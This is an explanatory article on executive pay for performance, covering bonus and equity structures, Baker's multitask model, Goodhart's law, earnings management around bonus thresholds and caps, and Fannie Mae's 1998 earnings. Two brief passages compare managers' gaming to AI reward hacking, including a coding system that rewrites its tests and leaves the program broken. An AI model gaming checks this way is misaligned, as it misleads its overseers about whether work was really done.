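# Executive pay for performance and how managers game the measures

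## What executive pay plans contain and what they are meant to do

Executive pay for performance ties what a company's top managers earn to measured results, such as profit or share price. Almost every large listed company in the United States pays its chief executive this way, and fixed salary now makes up about a tenth of the typical package.

Pay for performance responds to a problem that comes with dispersed ownership. Shareholders own a listed company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which hires a chief executive. Neither shareholders nor directors can see most of what the chief executive does, and often they would not know the best course of action even if they could. A self-interested manager might put off a painful restructuring or spend company money on an unnecessary jet. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, where the principal is the owner and the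 agent is the person hired to act for the owner.

The usual response is to pay for results. In *Executive Compensation*, a survey of the research, Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter (2017) trace the principle to a 1979 paper by the economist Bengt Holmström. Under this principle, pay should depend on any signal that adds information about whether the manager acted in the owners' interest. Actual plans rely on a few numbers, called performance measures, that a company can report and an auditor can check. Each measure stands in for the value that the owners want, and any gap between the two gives the manager a reason to work toward what the measure counts instead.

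### The parts of the package

Salary is the fixed part. It stays the same whether earnings and the share price rise or fall.

The annual bonus is usually cash, and it depends on the company's accounts for the year. Hodgson, Marchis-Mouren and Jones report in *CEO and Executive Compensation Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* that about 90% of companies use some measure of profit in their annual bonus plans, and that most plans combine two measures. The bonus rises with profit, up to a limit. A fall in the share price does not affect it unless the board has made the share price one of the measures. Many boards also award discretionary bonuses based on their own judgement of the year.

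A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now, called the strike price. Companies usually set the strike price at the market price on the day of the grant. If the strike price is $50 and the shares rise to $75, each option is worth $25. If the shares fall to $30, the holder does not use the option and misses out on a gain but loses no money.

Restricted stock is shares that a manager is granted now but can keep or sell only after a set time, often three years, and only if still employed at the company. Granted shares or options vest when they become the manager's own. Restricted stock rises and falls in value with the share price, so it is still worth something after the price drops.

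With performance shares, the number of shares a manager receives also depends on results over several years, usually three. The manager gets none if results fall below a threshold. Reaching the threshold earns a block of shares, and better results raise the number through a target to a cap. The most common measure is total shareholder return, the change in the share price plus dividends. Hodgson and colleagues found it in the long-term plans of nearly three quarters of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Performance-vesting stock is simpler and delivers either a fixed number of shares or none. Edmans and colleagues give the example of 10,000 shares that vest only if earnings per share stay above a set level in every year of the period.

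Suppose a company's shares trade at $50 and its board wants to grant $1 million each of restricted shares, performance shares and options. The restricted grant would be 20,000 shares. The performance grant would have a target of 20,000 shares and, in this example, a cap of 40,000. If the company values each option at a third of the share price, the option grant would be 60,000 options.

| Award | Share price rises to $75 | Share price stays at $50 | Share price falls to $30 |
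|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 restricted shares | $1.5 million | $1 million | $0.6 million |
| 60,000 options, strike price $50 | $1.5 million | nothing | nothing |
| Performance shares, results at the cap | $3 million | $2 million | $1.2 million |
| Performance shares, results at target | $1.5 million | $1 million | $0.6 million |
| Performance shares, results below the threshold | nothing | nothing | nothing |

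When the share price is above $75, the options pay more than the restricted stock. At $100, they pay $3 million and the restricted stock pays $2 million. With performance shares, good results tend to increase both the number of shares an executive receives and the price of each share. Earnings affect options and restricted stock only through the share price, but they can enter the formula for performance shares directly.

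Each of these awards is worth less to the manager than it costs the company, because a chief executive's career and much of their wealth are already tied to one firm, while an outside investor can spread risk across many. Edmans and colleagues cite estimates that executives would value a typical ten-year option at 40 to 60% below its market value. Shareholders bear that extra cost to motivate the manager or to keep them from leaving.

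### From cash to options to performance shares

Before the 1970s, American companies paid executives mainly through salaries and annual bonuses. In 1990 the economists Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy calculated that, at large firms between 1974 and 1986, a chief executive's wealth rose by $3.25 for every $1,000 added to the firm's value. They concluded that companies were paying their chief executives like bureaucrats.

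Other economists objected that even a tiny percentage of a huge company is worth a lot of money. Edmans and colleagues think the percentage matters for some decisions and the dollar value for others. In 2014 the median S&P 500 chief executive held stock and options equivalent to 0.34% of the company, worth about $67 million. Wasting $1 million on perks would have cost that person $3,400, while a restructuring that raised the share price by 10% would have brought in $6.7 million. Equity pay on this scale strongly motivates executives to raise the share price but does little to discourage waste.

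Options were already spreading when Jensen and Murphy wrote, and in the 1990s they took over. They made up 19% of the average S&P 500 chief executive's pay in 1992 and 49% in 2000, on Edmans and colleagues' figures. Median pay roughly tripled between 1992 and 2001, from $3.1 million to $10 million in 2014 dollars. Two rules favoured options over other kinds of pay:

- In 1993 Congress added Section 162(m) to the tax code. It stopped public companies from deducting more than $1 million a year in pay for each of their top executives, but exempted pay that counted as performance-based. Options with a strike price at the market price qualified. Restricted stock that vested with time alone did not, because it keeps some value even when the share price falls.
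- Under the accounting rules of the time, a company that granted such options recorded no expense. Restricted stock of the same value reduced reported earnings.

The accounting advantage ended when a new standard, issued in December 2004 and in force from mid-2005, required companies to charge the value of options against earnings. Although the economic cost of an option had not changed, options fell from 39% of chief executives' pay in 2002–04 to 22% in 2005–08 across the broader S&P 1500. *Could Stock Options Make a Comeback?*, which draws on surveys by the pay consultancy FW Cook, also identifies the new standard as the main reason for the decline.

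Performance shares took much of the place of stock options. Unlike time-vested stock, they qualified for the tax exemption as it then stood. Proxy advisers, the firms that tell large investors how to vote their shares, also pressed for performance conditions. Their influence grew after 2011, when American shareholders gained a regular non-binding vote on executive pay. Hylas and Sine (2025), in *Pulse on Pay*, found that the share of S&P 500 companies using performance shares rose from 76% in 2012 to 95%, while the share using options fell from 68% to 42%.

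The median S&P 500 chief executive received $17.5 million for 2025, according to Randall (2026) in *S&P 500 CEO pay hits $17.5M as equity awards reshape executive compensation*. The data come from the Conference Board, a business research group, which found that 91% of the companies used performance shares and 33% used options. Consultancies count awards differently, so their percentages do not match exactly. In *Pay Trends*, Malafis, Beleuta and colleagues (2026) examined 140 large companies and found that a chief executive's target package was 10% salary, 17% bonus and 73% long-term awards. Performance plans made up roughly 60% of the long-term awards, time-vested stock about 30% and options about 10%.

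The median is a better guide to CEO pay than the average, because one large award can distort the average. In Reuters' *S&P 500 CEO pay jumps to record as Musk-inspired compensation plans spread* (2026), the average for 2025 is $22.8 million without Elon Musk's award at Tesla and $340.1 million with it. Pay figures also rely on companies' estimates of what awards are worth on the day they are granted, and the amount executives later receive can be very different. In *2025 Top 250 Report*, Cohen, Kohn and Chiu (2025) compared the number of performance shares companies paid out with the target number. The gap between companies at the 75th and 25th percentiles was 100 percentage points in 2025, up from 65 in 2020.

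The mix of pay may soon shift again. Benedict and Sayo (2026) report in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season* that Institutional Shareholder Services, the largest proxy adviser, now counts time-vested stock in a company's favour if the manager must wait at least five years in total before selling. Fewer than one in ten S&P 500 companies grant stock on those terms.

### Three explanations of why pay looks as it does

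Economists disagree about what drives these patterns. One explanation is shareholder value, in which boards choose the contracts that leave owners best off, given the incentives a manager needs and what rival firms would pay for scarce talent. Another is rent extraction, in which executives have enough influence over their boards to take more than they would need to stay and do the job. This would explain why some companies put pay where shareholders will hardly notice it, such as in last-minute pension increases or consulting contracts for departed chief executives, and why pay tends to be higher where the chief executive also chairs the board. But rent extraction alone doesn't easily explain why pay soared from the mid-1970s to 2000, when shareholders' power over managers grew by most indicators. A third explanation is rules and taxes, which can operate alongside either of the others. Edmans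 and colleagues find that no single explanation fits all the evidence, though they think tax and accounting changes were probably the main reason the mix of pay changed in the 1990s and 2000s. A badly designed plan could therefore be a board's honest mistake, the result of a manager's influence, or a by-product of the tax code.

### A bonus plan in numbers

Suppose a board offers its chief executive an annual bonus that depends only on earnings per share, which is the year's profit divided by the number of shares. The board sets a target of $5.00.

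| Earnings per share | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Below $4.50 | nothing |
| $4.50 (threshold) | $1 million |
| $5.00 (target) | $2 million |
| $5.50 or more (cap) | $4 million |

The bonus rises in a straight line between each pair of points, so a result of $4.75 pays $1.5 million and one of $5.25 pays $3 million. The payout curve is the rule that converts a measured result into pay, and its slope is the amount the manager gains from one more cent of earnings per share. Each extra cent adds $20,000 between the threshold and the target, $40,000 between the target and the cap, and nothing past the cap. The cent that takes the result from $4.49 to the $4.50 threshold adds $1 million.

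This invented plan has ordinary proportions. In the study by Malafis and colleagues, the median target bonus for a chief executive was 162.5% of salary. At that ratio, a $2 million target goes with a salary of about $1.2 million, close to the median of $1.3 million in the Associated Press' *How AP and Equilar calculated CEO pay* (2026). In *2025 Top 250 Annual Incentive Plan Report*, Suh, Womark and Gibbons (2025) found that large companies typically set profit targets 6% above the previous year's result, which would put last year's earnings per share here at about $4.72. They also found a median payout of 120% of target for 2024, which in this plan would be $2.4 million, for earnings of $5.10 a share.

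### Gaming, fraud and reward hacking

Suppose that in November this chief executive expects earnings of $4.47 a share. Winning a profitable new customer would close the gap and please the owners. The chief executive could also close it by postponing a promising research project until January, lowering the estimate of how many customers will fail to pay their bills, or having the company record a sale that never happened.

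Everything on that list except the new customer is gaming, which means raising the measured result, or the pay it brings, without raising the value the measure stands for. The definition includes pay because some gaming changes the terms of an award, such as the date of an option grant, rather than the company's results.

Gaming may be legal or illegal. Managers may legally postpone research, even for a bad reason. Recording a fictitious sale is fraud, because the manager knowingly deceives the people who rely on the accounts. The estimate of unpaid bills falls between these cases, because accounting rules leave room for judgement. An optimistic estimate is fraudulent if the manager presents it as honest without believing it, but this is hard for an outsider to prove.

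Whether a manipulation is legal is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Edmans and colleagues regard manipulation as less damaging when it changes only the reported measure, by overstating estimates or booking sales in a different period. They consider it worse when managers change the business itself to lift a short-term figure, for instance by cutting research or advertising. A lawful cut can therefore cost shareholders more than an improper entry in the books. But not every cut is gaming, since some research projects should be stopped. To tell the difference, the board would need to know what the manager knows, and it pays for results because it lacks that knowledge.

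Engineers who train artificial intelligence face a similar problem, called reward hacking, in which an AI system scores highly on its training or test objective in a way its designers did not intend and would reject. For example, a coding system rewarded for passing tests may rewrite the tests and leave the program broken. People compare the two problems because in both cases someone who cannot reward the desired outcome directly rewards a number instead, and a capable agent finds ways to raise the number without achieving the outcome. Executive pay also has an unusually long written record, because American companies have had to disclose it in detail since the 1930s.

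## Why paying for a measure distorts effort

In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr described how armies, universities and companies make the mistake of rewarding one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), an update of his original article, gives the example of an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, but judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. New staff soon learned the office rule "When in doubt, pay it out!", because policyholders who received too little complained, but those who received too much often kept quiet.

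Kerr lists similar mistakes in how companies reward managers. They hope for long-term growth but reward quarterly earnings, or hope for ambitious objectives but reward "making the numbers". Kerr blames this partly on a fascination with simple, objective standards and partly on some parts of a job being easier to see than others. Kerr adds that the people giving the rewards may sometimes privately want the behaviour they get.

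The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed a related problem in central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by targeting the money supply, and each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that this prompted his offhand remark at a conference in Sydney that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once the authorities use it as a means of control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Goodhart also observes that authorities may overlook manipulation because they like to show that they have met their targets. A board that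 has announced a target for its chief executive faces the same temptation to overlook manipulation.

Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated in the same decade, also covers damage to the activity being measured. The more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of Campbell's examples is a teaching experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors earned more when pupils' test scores rose. They taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

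Kerr, Goodhart and Campbell generalised from cases. In the 1990s economists built models that show when rewarding a measure does harm and how much. Gibbons (1998), in *Incentives in Organizations*, credits such models with sharpening Kerr's argument.

### A model with one useful activity and one useless one

The model below follows the work of the economist George Baker, who published versions of it in 1992 and 2002. A manager chooses how much effort to put into two activities, e1 and e2. Together they create value for the owners:

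V = f1e1 + f2e2

Here f1 and f2 are the value of one more unit of each activity. The owners cannot base pay on V, because no court or auditor could verify it. They use a performance measure instead:

P = g1e1 + g2e2

The manager receives s + bP, where s is a fixed salary and b, the slope of the payout curve, is the extra pay for one more unit of P. The manager's burden from effort, in time and trouble, is (e1² + e2²)/2, so each further unit of effort adds more burden than the one before.

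One more unit of the first activity adds bg1 to the manager's pay and costs e1. The manager therefore chooses e1 = bg1 and, by the same reasoning, e2 = bg2. Neither choice depends on f1 or f2, so what the owners value has no effect on what the manager does.

The surplus is the value created minus the cost of the effort. Pay drops out of this sum because it only moves money from the owners to the manager. The owners still bear the cost of effort in the end, since they must set the salary high enough for the manager to accept the job. With the manager's choices filled in, the surplus is:

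b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2

In this formula f·g stands for f1g1 + f2g2, and |g|² stands for g1² + g2². The surplus is largest when b = (f·g)/|g|², and it then equals (f·g)²/(2|g|²). If the owners could pay for V directly, the surplus would be |f|²/2. Dividing the first amount by the second gives the share of the attainable surplus that the best contract reaches:

(f·g)² / (|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ

If f and g are drawn as arrows, θ is the angle between them. Baker used the cosine of this angle to gauge how well a measure matches the owners' goal. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, derives the squared cosine, which gives the share directly. The owners lose nothing by using the measure if the arrows point the same way, but it is useless for setting pay if the arrows are at right angles.

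Suppose f = (3, 0) and g = (3, 4). Each unit of the first activity, real work, adds 3 to both the value and the measure. Each unit of the second, pure gaming, adds 4 to the measure and nothing to the value. Then f·g is 9 and |g|² is 25, so the best slope is 9/25, or 0.36.

| Slope b | Real work e1 | Gaming e2 | Measure P | Value V | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
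| 0.36 | 1.08 | 1.44 | 9 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 0.72 | 2.16 | 2.88 | 18 | 6.48 | 6.48 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 25 | 9 | 12.5 | −3.5 |

Even the best contract reaches only 1.62 of a possible 4.5, or 36%. Beyond a slope of 0.36, the measure and the value keep rising, but the cost of effort rises faster. At a slope of 1, the manager does as much real work as the owners want, which by itself would yield the full 4.5. But the manager also does 4 units of gaming, which cost 8 and create nothing, so the owners would have done better to pay a flat salary and get no effort at all. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the law in similar terms, as pushing a metric until further optimization is ineffective or harmful.

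The example also reproduces Goodhart's observation. Suppose that before the bonus existed, the manager did some real work out of habit and had no reason to game. The measure P and the value V would both have equalled 3e1, so they would match perfectly in the company's records. A board that trusted those records would conclude that a unit of P is worth a unit of V and set the slope at 1, which produces the loss of 3.5. Once the bonus starts, each unit of P brings only 0.36 units of V. The best slope is also 0.36, because the board should pay for a unit of the measure what it is worth after the manager has responded to the bonus.

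### A noisy measure is a different problem

Luck can also make a measure misleading. An oil company's profit rises and falls with the oil price, whatever its chief executive does. This noise makes pay uncertain, and a manager who dislikes risk will want compensation for that, but it gives the manager no reason to do the wrong work.

Budde's version of the model includes both distortion and risk. If r measures how strongly the manager dislikes risk and σ² is the variance of the noise, the best slope becomes (f·g)/(|g|² + rσ²). With an undistorted measure, g = (3, 0), and enough noise that rσ² is 16, the best slope is again 0.36 and the surplus is again 1.62. Here the manager does no gaming, and the loss comes from the risk in the manager's pay and from the real work the owners forgo by keeping the slope low.

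Noise and distortion call for different remedies. Averaging results over several years or subtracting the results of rival firms reduces noise, but neither helps with a distorted measure if the manager can game it every year. Noise would also be harmless if the manager were indifferent to risk, but gaming would do just as much harm.

Evidence for the effect of noise is weaker than the formula suggests. If boards trade off incentives against risk, pay should depend less on performance in more uncertain businesses. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reported that empirical research had not clearly shown this.

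### How a measured task crowds out the rest

In the worked example, gaming wastes effort but does not reduce real work, because doing more of one does not make the other harder. But time spent on one task usually leaves less for another. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) builds its model around this competition for the agent's attention.

One example is teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores, which measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. Suppose a unit of effort on basic skills is worth 3, a unit on creative thinking is worth 4, and each extra unit on basic skills displaces half a unit on creative thinking. Ignoring noise, the best reward for a unit of effort on basic skills is its value minus the value of what it displaces, which is 3 − 4 × 0.5, or 1. If each unit displaced three quarters of a unit, the best reward would be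 zero, even though basic skills were valuable and the test measured them perfectly.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care goes into it, and work done without care is worthless. Without a bonus, the contractor is content to work a certain number of hours and does not mind how they are divided between speed and care, so a flat fee lets the homeowner choose the split. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour spent on care, so the contractor puts all the effort into speed. The flat fee is therefore the best contract, even for a contractor who does not mind risk. The bonus shifts all the effort because the contractor finds the two tasks interchangeable. If they were less so, a small bonus would shift only some of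 it.

The same reasoning may explain why fast-food franchisees who ran their own restaurants kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive on sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that franchisees also own the long-term value of the business, which gives them a reason not to neglect it for quick sales. An employed manager with a large sales bonus would have no such reason.

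A chief executive is somewhere between the two. The annual bonus rewards this year's profit, and shares give the executive a stake in the company's future, but only to the extent that the share price reflects that future.

### Why theory favours adding measures

Under Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle (1979), a board that already knows the company's profit should add a second measure to the manager's contract if that measure would reveal anything about the manager's actions that profit does not. If it would reveal nothing more, profit is called a sufficient statistic for those actions.

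The second number can be useful even if the owners don't value what it measures and the manager doesn't control it. For example, an airline's chief executive cannot set the price of fuel, but knowing the price helps the board judge how much of a good year was due to luck.

If an auditor in the worked example can measure gaming, e2, exactly, the board can pay 1 for each unit of P and deduct 4 for each unit of gaming. The manager's pay then depends only on 3e1, so gaming stops and the surplus reaches the full 4.5. A less reliable audit still helps. If its errors are large enough that rσ² for the audit is 1, the best combination of reward and deduction yields a surplus of about 2.38, compared with 1.62 without the audit.

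Two measures can solve the problem completely here because there are only two activities. A chief executive has far more ways to spend time than a board has measures, and Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a contract must then rely on aggregate information. The principle also treats each added signal as given, but a manager may learn to game the new measure too. In *Misaligned Agents* (2026), stronger incentives on a poorly measured activity make gaming worse, and the company's choice of manager is part of the remedy. Whether companies that use more measures get better results in practice is a separate question.

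### What the model leaves out

The board would have to know f, g and the manager's costs to find the slope of 0.36. Boards know these roughly at best, and the costs may not have the simple form that the cosine formula requires. In an example from Budde, doing one task makes the other easier, and the formula puts the attainable share of the surplus at one half instead of the correct three quarters. Bond and Gomes (2009) warn in *Multitask principal-agent problems* that the best contracts for managers with several tasks are generally "fragile" when conditions change slightly.

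The worked example also assumes that a manager without a bonus does nothing. Few salaried people behave that way, and Kerr acknowledges that some employees care about doing their job well without formal rewards. The more useful work a manager would do without a bonus, the less a board gains from one tied to a distorted measure. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises accounting research after Kerr for reducing reward systems to incentive pay and neglecting the other ways companies influence behaviour.

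Finally, the model assumes a fixed list of possible actions. Real managers look for new ones, and a larger bonus gives them more reason to look. The same problem arises with AI systems trained to raise a score. Suppose the manager in the worked example finds a better accounting trick, so that each unit of gaming adds 6 to the measure instead of 4. If the board leaves the slope at 0.36, the measure rises from 9 to 16.2, while the surplus falls from 1.62 to 0.32.

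## Bonus thresholds and caps, and how managers move results around them

In the model above, the manager earned the same amount for every unit of the measure. Most real bonus plans have kinks, where the slope of the payout curve changes. The hypothetical plan with a $5.00 target has a $1 million jump at the $4.50 threshold, a steeper slope above the target than below it, and a cap at $5.50. A chief executive who can shift profit between years can therefore raise total pay without raising total profit.

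### Four moves that leave total earnings unchanged

The table applies the plan to pairs of consecutive years.

| True earnings per share | Honest bonus | Move | Reported earnings per share | Bonus after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.45, then $5.00 | $2.0 million | Borrow 5 cents from the second year | $4.50, then $4.95 | $2.9 million |
| $5.80, then $5.00 | $6.0 million | Save 30 cents for the second year | $5.50, then $5.30 | $7.2 million |
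| $4.00, then $5.00 | $2.0 million | Take a further 50 cents of costs early | $3.50, then $5.50 | $4.0 million |
| $5.00, then $5.00 | $4.0 million | Push 50 cents into the second year | $4.50, then $5.50 | $5.0 million |

Borrowing 5 cents from the next year's earnings secures the $1 million threshold payment and reduces the next year's bonus by only $100,000. Saving works because the 30 cents above the cap earn nothing in the good year but $40,000 each in the next. Accountants call recording costs early in a bad year a "big bath". The bonus for that year is already lost, so a bigger loss costs the chief executive nothing and makes the following year look better. The last move works because the bonus rises faster above the target than below it, so two uneven years pay more than two steady ones.

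Of the four moves, only borrowing makes the first year look better than it was, so an auditor who looked only for inflated profits would miss the other three until the second year.

Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, recalls a manufacturer whose managers tried two of these moves. In September they announced a 10% price rise from 2 January, which gave customers a reason to order before the year ended. By November they could see they would miss their bonus targets anyway, and they announced the largest quarterly loss in the company's history.

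Some of these tactics also waste money. Jensen describes a heavy-equipment maker that shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands so that it could book the sales in time, then finished them at great cost in a warehouse near the customer.

### Signs of the moves in company accounts

*The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions* (Healy, 1984) compared the bonus contracts of 94 large American industrial companies with their accounts. It covered 1,527 company-years between 1930 and 1980, and the bonus plan had a cap in 447 of them. Healy looked at accruals, the part of reported earnings that is not cash received or paid in the period and so depends partly on managers' estimates. If managers respond to the threshold and the cap, accruals should be lower when earnings are below the threshold or above the cap, and higher in between.

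Under bonus plans with an earnings threshold but no cap, accruals averaged −3.7% of assets in years when earnings were below the threshold and −1.6% in other years. (Accruals are usually negative because they include depreciation.) Across all the plans studied, inventory accruals raised earnings in 80% of the years when earnings were between the threshold and the cap, compared with 59% of the years below the threshold and 69% of the years above the cap.

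Healy acknowledged a weakness in the threshold result. He counted a year as below the threshold if reported earnings fell short of it, but reported earnings include accruals. Low accruals therefore make a company more likely to fall short, so low accruals and missed thresholds would occur together even if no manager manipulated earnings.

Healy's evidence for the cap is better because he also compared companies with and without capped plans. He divided them into ten groups with similar cash flows, and in nine of those groups, companies that had passed their cap reported lower accruals than companies with no cap.

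In 1995 Robert Holthausen, David Larcker and Richard Sloan repeated Healy's test with confidential data on executives' actual bonuses. They too found that managers held earnings down once their bonuses had reached the maximum. They found no sign that managers did so below the threshold, and concluded that Healy's method had probably produced his result there. *Re-examining and Redefining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management* cites another 1995 study, by Gaver and colleagues, in which managers appeared to smooth earnings rather than take big baths, the opposite of Healy's pattern. The evidence that managers hold earnings down at the cap is therefore stronger than the evidence that bonus plans cause big baths.

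Later researchers could study the goals directly because companies began to disclose them. In *Compensation goals and firm performance*, Bennett, Bettis and colleagues (2017) found that far more companies beat their goals by a small margin than missed them by a similar one. The data cover 15 years at 750 large companies, according to Washington University in St. Louis, where two of the researchers worked. Many companies hit their profit goal exactly or beat it by a penny a share, while very few fell a penny short.

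This bunching does not prove gaming, because managers may have worked harder when the goal was close, or boards may have chosen goals they knew the company would reach. But in a 2015 draft, Bennett and colleagues reported that companies just above their earnings-per-share goals had unusually high accruals and spent less on research and development, as would be expected if managers were raising current earnings at the expense of later ones. The bunching was strongest for earnings goals, for plans with a single goal, and where pay rose more slowly beyond the goal than before it.

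The draft also found that chief executives who missed their goals were more likely to lose their jobs. A goal can therefore act as a threshold even if the bonus formula has none.

### Salespeople and the end of the quarter

Salespeople work under similar payout curves. In *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, Oyer (1998) studied American manufacturers between 1985 and 1992. Because companies end their financial years in different months, Oyer could separate the effect of the bonus calendar from seasonal demand. Compared with the middle of a company's financial year, sales were higher at the end and lower at the beginning.

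Part of that rise may come from extra work. In a 2008 article, Steenburgh examined the records of individual salespeople at one company and concluded that lump-sum bonuses mainly led them to work harder, rather than to move orders between periods. Both responses increase orders before the deadline, but only extra work adds sales over the whole year.

The cost of shifting sales between quarters is easier to see in prices. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a leading seller of business software whose commission rate rose as a salesperson sold more in a quarter. Salespeople having a good quarter earned a higher commission on a deal if they closed it before the quarter ended, and they could offer the customer a discount to sign. Larkin estimated that the resulting mispricing cost the company 6 to 8% of revenue. This was a single company with steep commissions and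 buyers who could wait, so the estimate can't be taken as typical of bonus plans.

The carmaker Chrysler paid its dealers on a similar curve in 2001. Dealers received $150 for each car if they sold between 75% and 99% of a monthly target, $250 if they reached the target, and $500 if they reached 110% of it. A dealer with a monthly target of 100 cars would receive $50,000 for selling 100 in each of two months, but $72,000 for selling 80 and then 120. In April Chrysler's sales fell 18%, while the industry's fell about 10%. Jensen thinks dealers who expected to miss the April target delayed sales until May, though he infers this from the incentives and press reports rather than from dealers' records.

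Managers can also reach their own targets through decisions about their subordinates. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior*, used data from 244 companies to study sales managers who were close to a quota. These managers have a personal reason to keep a weak salesperson or lower that person's quota, even if the company would gain from a replacement. According to Benson, this motive accounted for 13 to 15% of the decisions to keep poor performers or adjust their quotas.

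### Fannie Mae's 1998 earnings

Fannie Mae, a company chartered by the American government to buy mortgages from lenders, based its annual bonus pool entirely on earnings per share. For 1998 the threshold was $3.13, the target was $3.18, and the maximum bonus required $3.23. The company reported $3.2309 and paid out the full pool of $27.1 million. Earnings at the target would have produced a pool of $18.1 million.

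Interest rates fell in the autumn of 1998, and many homeowners repaid their mortgages early. According to the Congressional Research Service (2004), this created a $400 million expense, which accounting rules required Fannie Mae to charge against 1998 earnings. The company charged $200 million and put off the rest.

OFHEO's *Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae* (2006), by the company's federal regulator, traces how Fannie Mae reached its 1998 earnings figure. In August 1998 Lawrence Small, the chief operating officer, wrote to Franklin Raines, who was about to become chief executive, that he was fairly confident a "non-recurring earnings piggy bank" held enough to reach $3.21 a share. That would satisfy investors, he wrote, but the bonus pool would be noticeably smaller than the year before. In January 1999 Fannie Mae added another $3.9 million of income to its 1998 accounts.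 OFHEO concluded that without that entry the company would have missed the earnings target for maximum bonuses.

The postponed $200 million expense mattered far more. Fannie Mae's controller later equated one cent of earnings per share with about $15 million of pre-tax earnings. At that rate, recording the expense would have cut earnings per share by about 13 cents, to roughly $3.10, too low for anyone to receive a bonus under the formula.

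By OFHEO's figures, results in the surrounding years also landed close to the figure for the maximum bonus, except in 2001:

| Year | Earnings per share needed for the maximum bonus | Where the reported result landed |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $2.48 | 0.4 cents below |
| 1997 | $2.84 | 0.8 cents below |
| 1999 | $3.69 | 3.0 cents above |
| 2000 | $4.27 | 1.3 cents above |
| 2001 | $4.93 | 27.0 cents above |
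| 2002 | $6.29 | 2.6 cents above |
| 2003 | $7.32 | 2.9 cents below |

The large gap in 2001 came after short-term interest rates fell by more than four percentage points, which lifted profits well past the cap. That November the controller told Raines about ideas for moving income into later years and an adjustment that would lower the 2002 forecast to $6.30.

The table doesn't show how much of the match came from adjusting earnings and how much from choosing convenient targets. The board normally set each year's target around the start of the year, after management had made its forecasts. The documents for 1998 give clearer evidence, because investors expected $3.21 and only the bonus plan gave managers a reason to reach $3.23. Builder's *Under Fire* reported that Raines disputed the regulator's first findings when they came out in 2004.

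### Why a good year can make the next one harder

Many boards use this year's result to set next year's target, a practice called ratcheting. This avoids paying managers repeatedly for the same improvement, but it also gives them a reason to hold improvements back.

Suppose the board in the invented plan sets each year's target at the previous year's result and keeps the threshold 50 cents below it and the cap 50 cents above. The chief executive finds a way to raise earnings permanently from $5.00 to $6.00 a share. If the chief executive makes the whole improvement at once, the first year's bonus is capped at $4 million. The second year's target is then $6.00, and meeting it earns a bonus of $2 million. If the chief executive instead raises earnings to $5.50 in the first year and $6.00 in the second, the bonus is $4 million in both years. The slower route brings the chief executive $2 million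 more and costs the owners 50 cents a share in first-year earnings.

Ratcheting can discourage extra effort even without a cap. Jensen's example is a manager who could raise performance by 10%, but only by working harder every year from then on. The owners would benefit every year, but the manager would get a higher bonus only in the first. Ratcheting also makes a big bath more attractive, since a terrible result lowers the next target.

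Jensen estimates the productivity lost to such behaviour from a study of machine-shop workers. The sociologist Donald Roy worked in the shop for almost a year and secretly recorded how he and his fellow workers limited their output. Roy calculated that productivity would have risen by 33 to 150% if they had stopped. From this, Jensen suggests possible gains of 50 to 100% wherever similar problems exist. A single machine shop is weak evidence for that claim, especially for executives, whose output is much harder to measure.

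### Jensen's straight line

Jensen proposes that companies keep budgets for planning but remove targets from pay. The bonus would vary in a straight line with performance, with no threshold or cap. For example, a chief executive might receive $2 million for earnings of $5.00 a share, plus or minus $30,000 for each cent above or below. Moving 5 cents of earnings per share from one year to another would then add $150,000 to one bonus and take $150,000 from the other.

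Managers would also have less reason to mislead the board about what they can achieve, because a lower target would no longer raise their pay. Jensen describes a drinks company whose regional sales chief predicted low demand so that the forecast would be easy to beat. The operations staff believed the forecast, and the region ran out of the company's main product over a holiday season.

To prevent ratcheting, the board would have to fix the line for several years. It could build in expected growth, but it couldn't move the line in response to results.

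A straight-line bonus removes the reward for moving profit between years, but not for inventing it. Every false cent would still pay $30,000, and Jensen says companies would still need good controls and heavy penalties. Goals can also encourage dishonesty when no money depends on them. Jensen cites an experiment by Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues in which people reported their own performance. Among those close to a goal, 48% of reports were false when reaching it brought a reward and 35% when it did not. In similar circumstances, people told only to do their best lied 15% of the time.

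Targets can also have benefits. A review that Jensen cites found positive results in about 90% of more than 500 goal-setting studies, and an average improvement of 16% in real organisations. Jensen guesses that the losses from gaming usually exceed this gain, but concedes that good statistical evidence is lacking.

### Why companies keep the kinks

In *Recognition Rules and Accounting-Based Compensation*, Bonham (2019) looks to accounting itself to explain why thresholds and caps remain so common if they do so much harm. Companies also have more practical reasons for using them.

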